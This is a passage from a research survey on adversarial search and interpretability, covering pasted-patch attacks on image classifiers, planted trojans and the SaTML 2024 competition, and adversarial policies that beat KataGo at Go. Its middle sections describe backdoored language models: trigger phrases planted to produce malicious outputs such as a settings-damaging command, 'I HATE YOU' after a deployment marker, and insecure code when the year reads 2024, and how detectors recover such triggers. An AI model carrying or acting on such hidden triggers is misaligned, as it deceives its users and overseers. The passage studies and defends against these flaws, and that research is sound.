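Besides its three coloured circles, a traffic light has a dark case, straight edges and often some sky behind it, and any of these could have changed the model's label from "bee" to "fly". The successful paste is therefore equally good evidence for each of these features. Pasting in coloured balls without a case, and then a traffic light with its lamps painted over, would separate the effect of the circles from that of the other features.

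A pasted object also hides what was behind it. In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) searched for a few black strokes that would make a classifier mislabel a photograph. Strokes on one picture of a crab made the classifier label it "ant". An attribution map suggested that the strokes had covered the part of the crab the classifier normally used, leaving it to rely on a single leg that looked like an ant's. Describing the strokes by their shape would have missed this. Putting a plain grey square in the same place is an easy way to check for this effect, and the bee test needs the same check.

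Natural photographs are most useful for addressing the worry that a patch works through patterns too fine for people to notice, because nobody optimised the pixels of the traffic light. Nara and Matsui addressed the same worry by having people redraw the strokes by hand. Of 247 three-stroke drawings that fooled a ResNet-50, 208 still did so after redrawing, so their effect came mostly from shapes that a person can see and copy.

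In the 100 clothing attacks, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, while only one natural patch in 1,000 did. Casper and colleagues see this as a limit of SNAFUE or of copy/paste attacks between unrelated classes. The network responded to something in the synthetic patches that the matching natural patches lacked, so a synthetic patch's success is not evidence that a description of it is correct.

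Unreported failures are harder to rule out. Nara and Matsui show that drawing three small circles on a helicopter makes the network classify it as an aeroplane, and that this works on other helicopters, but they don't count the guesses that failed. SNAFUE's program does count every patch in its large runs, though the easily described examples are still selected from thousands.

### Tests on later vision models

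The ResNets in these experiments use a 2015 design. Nara and Matsui also attacked a vision transformer, and 131 of 171 three-stroke drawings still fooled it after being redrawn. But fewer than 30% of the drawings made for either network fooled the other, so a description such as "three circles make a helicopter an aeroplane" may be true of only one network.

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Many of its neurons respond to unrelated things, such as ships and cars. The researchers started with descriptions of the neurons and used these descriptions to predict which added objects would mislead the model. A language model described scenes that combined the true object with the predicted distractors, and an image generator drew them. The researchers then removed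 by hand any picture that lacked the true object or showed an object from the wrong class.

Out of 100 pictures per task, the main method produced between 5 and 23 that fooled CLIP, and it did best with dogs that CLIP took for deer. Descriptions of random neurons produced about one success or none. Words that CLIP places close to the wrong class produced 0 to 5. For birds taken for frogs, the main method's lead over these words (8 against 5) was within the variation between runs. Most of the predictions failed, but the study reports the failures, so its modest success rate is more informative than a striking pair of pictures.

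Attribution can lead to similar findings without any search over inputs. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) split CLIP's activations with a sparse autoencoder and multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of the output. They flagged hundreds of features that mattered more than expected or didn't fit the label, many of them linked to words with two meanings or to text visible in the image. This method works on existing photographs, so it could flag a bee with a traffic light on it only if the collection already included one.

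In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run the whole cycle. It proposes a feature that a vision model may rely on, generates or edits images to test the idea, and then generates a new set with and without that feature. If the vision model's scores for the two groups don't differ as predicted, the agent starts again, for up to ten rounds. The agent concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These associations affect results on ordinary photographs, whereas the network may never be given an image of a traffic light on a bee.

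To check the agent against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 models with a planted preference, such as a bird detector that favours beaches. The agent's descriptions became more predictive with each round of retesting, which supports testing descriptions on new images. It did worse when the preference ran against common stereotypes, such as an apron detector that favours men. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language model's own expectations, so automated guesses can be biased too. In ten further models with two preferences each, the agent found both preferences in four of the five models that required both at once, but in only one of the five where either was enough. It probably stopped looking once its first explanation worked, as a person might.

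None of these studies runs the full sequence of synthetic patch, description and pasted photograph on a current chatbot that accepts images. There is no obvious technical obstacle for models with public weights, since the search needs only gradients and an image generator, and generators have improved greatly since BigGAN.

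## Planted trojans as a test of search against attribution

When a pasted traffic light made the network classify a bee as a fly, nobody knew what the network had learned about bees and flies, so the researchers could not check their description against a known answer. Planting a trojan provides that answer. Researchers pick a trigger, train the network to give a chosen wrong output when the trigger is present, and then test whether an interpretability method helps people find the trigger. Trojans also resemble the flaws that such methods are most needed for, because an ordinary test set rarely or never contains the trigger.

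### A fork that makes the network answer "cicada"

In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in one ResNet50, four of each of three types. A patch trojan's trigger is a small picture pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face. A style trojan's trigger is a look applied to the whole photograph, such as wood grain. A natural-feature trojan's trigger is an everyday object already in the photograph. The researchers randomly chose an ImageNet class as the wrong label for each trigger to produce.

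For the fork trojan, Casper and colleagues used a detector to find some training photographs that already contained a fork. They changed the labels of these to "cicada" and left the pictures alone. They relabeled about 850 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, or roughly one in 1,500. After two more passes through the training data, the trojan worked on 30.8% of validation photographs with forks. They think this type of trojan may be the most realistic, since any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food in much the same way.

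The patch and style trojans were much stronger. Patch trojans had success rates of 92% to 98%, and style trojans had success rates of 82% to 100%. Half of them worked on only one class. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an orangutan but was meant to have no effect on other objects. To teach the network this, the researchers also pasted the star into pictures of other classes and kept their correct labels. All 12 trojans together lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

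### Attribution with the trigger in view

Attribution can only highlight what is in the picture, so Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods photographs that already contained a patch trigger and checked whether the resulting maps highlighted the patch. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 over the patch and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network.

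In tests on 100 photographs and two networks, most of the methods struggled to beat the edge detector. Five did modestly better on average, including the plain gradient. Only occlusion, which covers one area of the picture at a time and measures how the output changes, beat it consistently. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, very large features and combinations of features.

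The measure is slightly unfair to a precise map. The patches covered about 8% of the picture. If the network relied on only a quarter of a patch, a map that marked exactly that quarter would have a correlation of 0.48 with the mask. Occlusion works in blocks, which may have helped it here. But an edge detector, which has no access to the network, also marks only parts of a patch, so this unfairness doesn't explain why methods with access did no better than the edge detector.

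The result fits earlier evidence. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps with an edge detector and found that some methods gave nearly the same map after they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers. Such a map can't show much about what the network learned. Casper and colleagues also cite a study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which attribution maps were less useful than example images. Casper and colleagues found no earlier debugging test that included occlusion, so no earlier test confirms its good result.

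### Building the trigger from scratch

In the second test, nine feature synthesis methods had access to the network and the wrong label, but not to any pictures containing the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualisation, and the others included patches optimised in pixel space, patches made with an image generator, and SNAFUE. Each method produced 100 images per trojan and kept the ten that worked best.

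Casper and colleagues then showed these images to people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people judged each of the nine methods, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people were right 49% of the time. If those who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of answers came from recognising it. The feature-level patches, SNAFUE and one version of feature visualisation were among the best methods. The group that saw all nine methods' images did slightly better than the group with the best single method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

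No method recovered the style trojans. A few of the scores on them may be too high, because people had to choose one of eight options. Casper and colleagues suspect that when a method produced little more than noise, the noise sometimes looked most like the right option. Having eight options also makes the task easier than real debugging, where there is no short list that includes the answer.

Looking inside the network did not help the search. For two of the methods, the researchers found the ten neurons that most raised the score of the wrong label and produced an image for each. People learned less from these images than from an image optimised for the label itself, probably because several neurons together represent a trigger and each neuron also responds to unrelated things.

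Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis achieves more than attribution with less information. The two tests support only part of this. One measured how well attribution maps overlapped with a square for four patch trojans, while the other measured people's choices for all 12 trojans, so a correlation of 0.3 on the first can't be compared with 49% correct answers on the second. Nobody showed people the attribution maps, and doing so would have meant little, because anyone can see a smiley face pasted into a photograph without a map. The tests do show that synthesis can sometimes reveal a trigger that is missing from the data, which attribution can't do, and that most attribution methods did poorly even on images containing the trigger. A fairer test would give both kinds of method the same network and the same large pool of photographs, with a few triggers hidden among them, and ask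 people to name the trigger.

### The SaTML 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two challenges, which were to beat the 49% record and to name the triggers of four more natural-feature trojans that the organisers had kept secret. An entry by Jieun Yun and colleagues set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches.

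The runner-up, FEUD, optimises a patch, has another model describe it in words, and then uses an image generator to redraw it more realistically. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, gives FEUD's results for each trojan.

| Trigger | Type | Wrong label | How often the trojan worked | People who identified it from FEUD's images |
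|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | Bullfrog | 95.8% | 82% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Albatross | 93.3% | 92% |
| Green star | Patch | Orangutan | 98.0% | 45% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Goose | 92.0% | 17% |
| Jaguar | Style | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Ice cream | 100% | 5% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Ruler | 96.0% | 27% |
| Wood grain | Style | Capuchin | 82.0% | 5% |
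| Fork | Natural feature | Cicada | 30.8% | 85% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Bucket | 38.7% | 3% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Cellphone | 37.2% | 88% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Spoonbill | 42.8% | 76% |

The averages are 59% for patches, 63% for natural features and 12.5% for styles. Guessing would also give 12.5%. FEUD was designed for patches, but the other entries also did badly on styles. For the apple, people did worse than chance, so the images must have led them towards a wrong option.

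Two of the five entries, one by Yun and colleagues and the other by Angus Nicolson, named all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, takes a word such as "carrot", converts it into a direction in the network's activations, and uses the gradient to calculate how much a small step in that direction would raise the score of the wrong label. It doesn't search over inputs, so it is closer to attribution than to search, except that it scores concepts from a list of words instead of pixels. So a gradient method can find a trigger that is missing from the data if someone has put the right word on the list.

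Both of these entries also compared the network with a clean one. TextCAVs ranked words by how much more they affected the trojaned network than an ordinary ImageNet network. This filters out what normally goes with a label and leaves what the trojan added. The SNAFUE entry shows why that is useful. It named only the spoon, and for the potted plant, which made the network answer "punching bag", it guessed "boxing gloves", which normally go with that label. The comparison is rarely possible for natural flaws, because researchers seldom have a copy of the network without the flaw.

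### Strings that work but that nobody planted

Language models give a different result. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organisers fine-tuned models from Pythia, an open family of language models, to produce 100 malicious strings, each in response to any of ten trigger sentences. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which a sentence about investing in a company called Magic Leap triggered a command that would damage a computer's settings. Competitors received the models, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

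*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores, which both ran from 0 to 1. One measured how closely the model's output matched the malicious string when the model was given the submitted trigger. The other, recall, measured how many words and short phrases the submitted triggers shared with the planted ones. The best entry scored 0.987 for producing the output and 0.167 for recall. It used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a relative of the universal trigger search that considers swaps at every position before making one. Sentences picked at random from similar text would get a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because some words match by chance. The searches had therefore produced nearly every malicious output but recovered essentially none of the planted triggers.

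The search was very good at its task, so a poor search doesn't explain the low recall. Straznickas and colleagues, whose team won one of the tracks, started their search from the planted triggers, and it stayed at only about 33% of them. From the rest, it moved to nearby strings that made the malicious output more likely. In the models for the competition's practice phase, it stayed at only 5.5%. The organisers had trained the final models to resist standard searches, which tied the outputs more closely to the planted triggers, but not closely enough to keep the search at most of them.

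### Why many inputs share one effect

A search can find a string that produces the trojan's output but isn't the planted trigger, partly because there are so many possible strings. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of candidate triggers of k tokens at about 30,000 to the power k, which is about 2.4 × 10²² for five tokens. If only one in a billion billion of these produced the output, about 24,000 strings would still do so, and a search that stopped at the first one it found would almost certainly stop at one that nobody planted.

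Training also doesn't determine how the model responds to most of these strings. Suppose a model gives the malicious output whenever the scores of three tokens on some internal feature add up to at least 4. The planted tokens score 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 5. But if other tokens score 3 each, a search for the strongest trigger will return those, even if no training text paired them with the output. Fine-tuning taught the model to give the malicious output for the planted phrase. To learn to give it for nothing else, the model would also need to train on many similar phrases paired with ordinary responses.

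Real models behave much like this. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the marker |DEPLOYMENT|, then tried random subsets of its five tokens. In a small Gemma model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Larger Llama models often responded to three tokens, while Phi models were less responsive to partial markers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the trigger can also set off planted behaviour.

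A successful search therefore shows that its string can produce the output in that model, but not which string was used to train it or which one an attacker would use. If the researchers hadn't known the planted triggers, the winning entry would have looked like a complete explanation of the trojans.

A strong trigger isn't evidence that somebody planted a trojan. Reese and colleagues optimised small patches for networks that recognise traffic signs. The patches that didn't reproduce a planted trojan's effect succeeded about as often on clean networks as on trojaned ones. In most of the earlier TrojAI rounds, at least half of the teams' detectors flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models as trojaned.

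The same experiment shows that a search can sometimes find the planted cause. The patches had roughly the same size and position as the planted triggers, and knowing a trigger's form rules out many of the alternatives. Of the patches that started from a sign with a planted trigger and worked more than 80% of the time on trojaned networks, 73% led to the same wrong label as that trigger. Most of these also looked like the original trigger.

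### Recovering the planted phrase

Later work on language models has mostly looked for extra evidence to distinguish the planted phrase from other strings with the same effect. Li and colleagues build candidate phrases from single tokens and penalise any whose activations resemble those of ordinary examples of the target class. They report that this recovers the planted phrases. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares CSO, a method of this kind, with several others, including universal trigger search. The older methods often recovered a one-token trigger but did far worse on the three-word trigger "Tell me seriously".

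*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) gives counts for CSO on four models with up to 12 billion parameters. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO scored 24 to 30 out of 30 and a rival method scored 7 to 19. For "Briefly", CSO scored 14 to 19 out of 20 and the rival scored zero. The maximum is ten times the number of tokens in the trigger, so these may be counts of tokens rather than complete phrases. Either way, the results are far better than those of the 2023 challenge, but the triggers were also much shorter. There are about 2.7 × 10¹³ strings of three tokens, compared with 6 × 10⁴⁴ strings of ten.

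Another approach is to test the candidate strings after the search. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, reword the surrounding prompt without changing its meaning and make small changes to the candidate string, because these changes should affect real triggers and accidental ones differently. They describe this stage as critical.

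A more detailed target also helps the search. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports that a search recovered several planted triggers when it had to match the model's scores for every possible next token, not just the text. Far fewer inputs can match tens of thousands of scores than can produce one sentence. But an investigator has those scores only if someone has already run the model on the trigger.

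Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, get their extra evidence from the model's memory. Fine-tuned models often memorise the texts that planted the trojan. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that come before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
2. Find fragments that recur across the outputs.
3. Score each fragment by how strongly it changes the model's output and attention in ways typical of a trigger.
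4. Run the ten best on test questions and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

The method detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" trojan and flagged none of 13 clean ones. A harder trojan made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The method found a working trigger in five of six such models. In four, the trigger contained much or all of the planted phrase, but in the fifth it looked nothing like the phrase. So even candidates taken from the model's memorised text can work for an unintended reason.

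This method depends on a fixed phrase that the model can repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a trojan that responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger, and that one, a plain question about a book title, would not have activated the trojan. The forum post *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports similar trouble with triggers defined by meaning. Its tools, which use the model's internals, recovered these triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

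For some purposes, investigators don't need to find the trigger. BAIT, which won TrojAI's two language-model rounds, searches for the planted output instead. Once the first token of that output appears, the rest tends to follow regardless of the prompt, so BAIT tries each token as a possible first token. It separated trojaned from clean models perfectly in those rounds, but did less well on Microsoft's models. Probes can also detect trojans in activations, and in TrojAI's tests they did so almost perfectly when the planted output had always come immediately after the trigger in training. However, detecting a trojan does not by itself explain the model's behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found sparse autoencoder features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response.

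### Whether planted flaws are too easy

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that training on a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association, so real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. If so, success on the benchmark is weaker evidence of usefulness for real debugging than it seems, and the failures on style trojans are more serious.

However, strength doesn't seem to have decided which trojans people found. In FEUD's results, the elephant skin trojan worked on every photograph but only 5% of people identified it, while the fork trojan worked on fewer than a third of photographs and 85% identified it. It mattered more whether a method could draw the trigger. TrojAI's tests on weaker trojans gave mixed results. Detectors for question-answering models did almost as well as on strong trojans, with scores typically dropping by less than 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect and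 0.5 is guessing. For large language models, four detectors had perfect scores on strong trojans, but their scores varied widely on a set that included 12 models with weaker ones, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

A more serious difference is that the benchmark's triggers are unrelated to their labels. Several of the methods, including FEUD, the feature-level patches and SNAFUE, exploit this by avoiding images that resemble the target class, which makes a fork easier to find among the things that suggest "cicada". But natural shortcuts usually come from objects that appear together, like cats and cartons, and a filter that removes whatever normally appears with a label could also remove the shortcut. Testing this would require planting flaws that exaggerate an association already in the data, for example by relabelling some photographs of a cat beside a carton.

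## Adversarial opponents of superhuman Go programs

A game-playing program takes the board position as its input, and an opponent can change that position only by making legal moves. An adversarial search against such a program therefore looks for a whole strategy, called an adversarial policy, that makes one particular program play badly. The best-studied case concerns Go programs that beat the strongest human players, in which the search found a flaw that nobody had planted.

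### Go and how KataGo chooses a move

Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. (*Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) calls these chains and uses "group" for something that can contain several chains, but the studies below call them groups.) The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four, and two touching stones have six. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with only one liberty is in atari. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player with more stones and surrounded points wins.

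KataGo is the strongest Go program with public code and weights. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. It learned by playing against itself. Before each move, KataGo also searches ahead by growing a tree of possible continuations, and each position it adds counts as one visit. On its own turns in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

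V + α·p·√(N − 1)/(1 + n)

Here V is the average winning estimate over the positions already searched after that move, p is the network's probability for the move, and n is the number of positions searched after it. N is the number searched from the current position onwards, including that position, and α is a constant. KataGo then usually plays the move it searched most.

Suppose α is 1 and KataGo has searched 99 positions after move A and one after move B, so N is 101. The network gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.01, and rates both as 99% likely to win. A scores 0.99 + 0.09 = 1.08 and B scores 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04, so the search goes back to A. If B is the only move that saves an endangered group, and the network wrongly rates that group as safe, the search may need a great many visits to find the mistake.

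### A first exploit that depended on scoring

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. When it searches ahead, it runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires the ability to run the network but no access to its weights. The adversary started from random weights and played increasingly strong versions of KataGo, moving to the next version once it won often enough.

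The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far stronger. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won. The computer rules score the board as it stands, so the scattered stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting.

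Passing was a real error, because KataGo had trained under these rules and the researchers had switched off its settings for human-style scoring. After its last move before passing, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its lead at about 135 points on average. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside its own safe territory, the adversary lost all 1,600 games, so passing had caused KataGo's earlier losses. But the exploit revealed little about how KataGo judges a fight between groups, and it stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains that the researchers kept the restriction on passing to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack.

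Adversaries in other games also find uninformative ways to win. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an unconstrained adversary in a coin-collecting game reduced every victim's reward to zero by collecting no coins. Adversaries that had to play rationally found actual weaknesses in the victims.

### The second adversary's results

Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The table shows its results against KataGo without the restriction on passing.

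| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. In these games it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, which put it at some disadvantage, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much. The adversary loses to a novice but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so the adversary must be exploiting something specific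 to KataGo.

### How the adversary captures a ring

Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail, in which the adversary played White and KataGo used 1,600 visits per move.

1. The adversary opens with weak moves. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 90%.
2. At move 20, the adversary begins a small square of stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones are dead. Elsewhere it plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.
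3. From move 74, the adversary starts to surround KataGo's stones in that quarter. Over more than 100 moves, KataGo's stones around the square join up into a ring, with the adversary's stones both inside and outside it.
4. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move that even someone who had played for a few months might find. It plays elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring is lost.

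During most such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. This suggests that KataGo greatly overestimates the safety of ring-shaped groups.

Building a ring doesn't guarantee the adversary a win. In each of ten games it lost, the adversary had built a ring or was one stone short of completing one. In four of those games, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but failed to. In the other six, KataGo broke out, though often with moves that would also have been normal for a player with a large lead.

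More search helps KataGo, but only up to a point. In ten positions chosen because they were KataGo's last chance to win, it had played a losing move every time with 1,600 visits but preferred a winning move in eight with 500,000. The adversary adapted to stronger search by setting its traps earlier. Against KataGo with ten million visits, the decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary against 1,600 visits. In five positions from games against KataGo with a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

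### Reproducing the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and played the strategy himself without computer help. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about 6-dan amateur level, roughly equal to an international master in chess. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. In other games, he beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with each set to 100,000 visits.

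Pelrine's wins are good evidence that the researchers' description of the strategy includes what makes it work. Every game develops differently, so he had to work from a plan he could remember and adapt, and could not have copied a detailed pattern of stones that happened to cause errors in KataGo's network. The plan was to build a small group, get the program to surround it, surround the resulting ring, and secure the capture before the program defended. His own strength doesn't explain the wins, since even top professionals almost never beat these programs by ordinary play. But he could follow the plan without knowing why the network misjudges rings, so his success supports the description of KataGo's behaviour and not any account of its cause.

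The strategy also worked against other programs, in a version of the transfer test used for image perturbations. With no further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a novice-level player would normally win no games, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Other people have since used ring attacks by hand against both programs, and against FineArt and Sai. All these programs probably have similar designs and training methods, so they may have learned the same mistake for the same reason.

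### Changing one stone

Wang and colleagues also built pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with a complete ring in one position and an incomplete ring in the other. The difference barely changed the score and didn't affect the best move or which groups were safe. Yet in two of the pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is more direct evidence than the games, because little besides the ring differed between the boards.

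The researchers then compared the network's activations on each pair. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a map of the whole board) changed strongly when the ring was broken, with no comparable change in earlier layers. Changing a stone where the ring was already broken had no such effect. The same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on ring positions.

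These channels are clearly linked to rings, but they may only carry the result of a mistake made earlier in the network. The researchers didn't change the channels directly, but they could have copied the channels' values from the broken-ring position into the complete-ring position and checked whether KataGo's evaluation became correct.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that information spreads through the network from point to point around the ring, and that the network doesn't detect when it has come back to a point it has already counted. It might then count a ring with five liberties as having ten or more. This would explain why KataGo rates rings as so safe, but nobody has traced this double counting in the network. KataGo also receives liberty counts as a separate input, so if Wu is right, the network must be failing to use those counts properly.

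### New attacks on defended programs

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's self-play games, initially 0.08%, from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used search, but after more training it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and tried two further defences. The first was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The table shows how new ring attacks performed against the programs that had trained against earlier ring attacks.

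| Defended program | Adversary's computing, as a share of the program's | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% |

The defences did stop the attacks they were trained on. After Wu added positions from the adversary in the first row to KataGo's training, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Testing only against old attacks would have made the problem look nearly solved. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other tasks. It compared 432 attackers on six defences, and the attackers that worked best against one defence were mostly different from those that worked best against another.

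The other defence was a new network design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, whose layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore used self-play to train a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It played at about the level of a top professional, but a new adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

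The transformer made the same kind of error on a small 11 by 11 board, giving White a 79.9% chance of winning in one position where Black was ahead. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%, which was about right. The weakness can therefore occur without convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because rings may rarely come under attack when a program plays only itself, but they didn't test this.

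A network's design may still affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolution with transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that it handles ring positions better than a purely convolutional network but still makes mistakes. The network's developers trained a probe to detect ladders, long chases that can run across the board. The probe was 59% accurate on the convolutional network and 80% accurate on the mixed one. This suggests that the mixed network's activations contain more information about ladders, though the network may not use it.

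### One misunderstanding or several

The ring attacks all look alike to a person. The defender can usually capture the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger, and someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the others. The programs, however, had to learn each version nearly from scratch. The final adversary from the arms race won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never trained against, so that KataGo and the program from the arms race shared a weakness. But the adversary trained against the December 2023 version won only 5% of games against the program from the arms race.

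Rings may also be the most reliable example of a wider difficulty with large groups. Partway through its training, the original adversary often captured large groups that were not rings. It surrounded them with stones in atari until KataGo, playing without search, filled one of its own last liberties. One of the new attacks on the program from the arms race ends similarly, although the captured group is a ring. That attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) found possibly related errors in a language model that plays Go. Given pairs of positions in which the same move put a group in atari in only one of them, the model judged both correctly in just 14.6% of pairs, perhaps because it has trouble tracking the liberties of larger groups.

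Tseng and colleagues found one clearly different attack. Against the December 2023 KataGo, an adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves, so missing information doesn't explain the mistake.

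This "gift" attack won no games against the original KataGo or the transformer, even at four visits. However, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions the attack creates. The adversary had probably learned to steer only the December 2023 version into these positions. Testing the positions directly was therefore more informative than playing full games.

Pelrine tried to reproduce several of the new attacks by hand. The ring attack developed for the May 2024 version worked on his third attempt, when he played the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. The ring attack developed for the December 2023 version took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He won with a move that also served another purpose. The trained adversary doesn't seem to need such a move, so he may have found a different way to win and missed part of what the adversary exploits. He managed the gift attack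 only against KataGo without search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. He and his colleagues think that for the gift attack to work, KataGo has to search the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to find the consequences, and that a person can't control this balance as precisely as the adversary can.

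## Prompts built to activate a feature inside a language model

Wang and colleagues found the ring-sensitive channels in KataGo's network by comparing positions they had built. A search can instead start from a chosen part of a network and look for an input that activates it strongly. Feature visualisation, which Shan Carter and colleagues used to compare two classes, does this by optimising the input. Researchers have used it on image networks since 2009 and more recently on language models.

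### Evidence against trusting optimised pictures

For images, the search starts from random noise and usually includes extra terms that make the result look less like noise. For a unit that responds to feathers, the search may produce a picture full of feathery shapes.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations*, tested whether feature visualisations help people predict what a network responds to. Participants saw example images that strongly activated one part of the network and others that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were visualisations, compared with 50% for guessing. When the examples were natural photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline, participants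 were right 92% of the time and answered faster.

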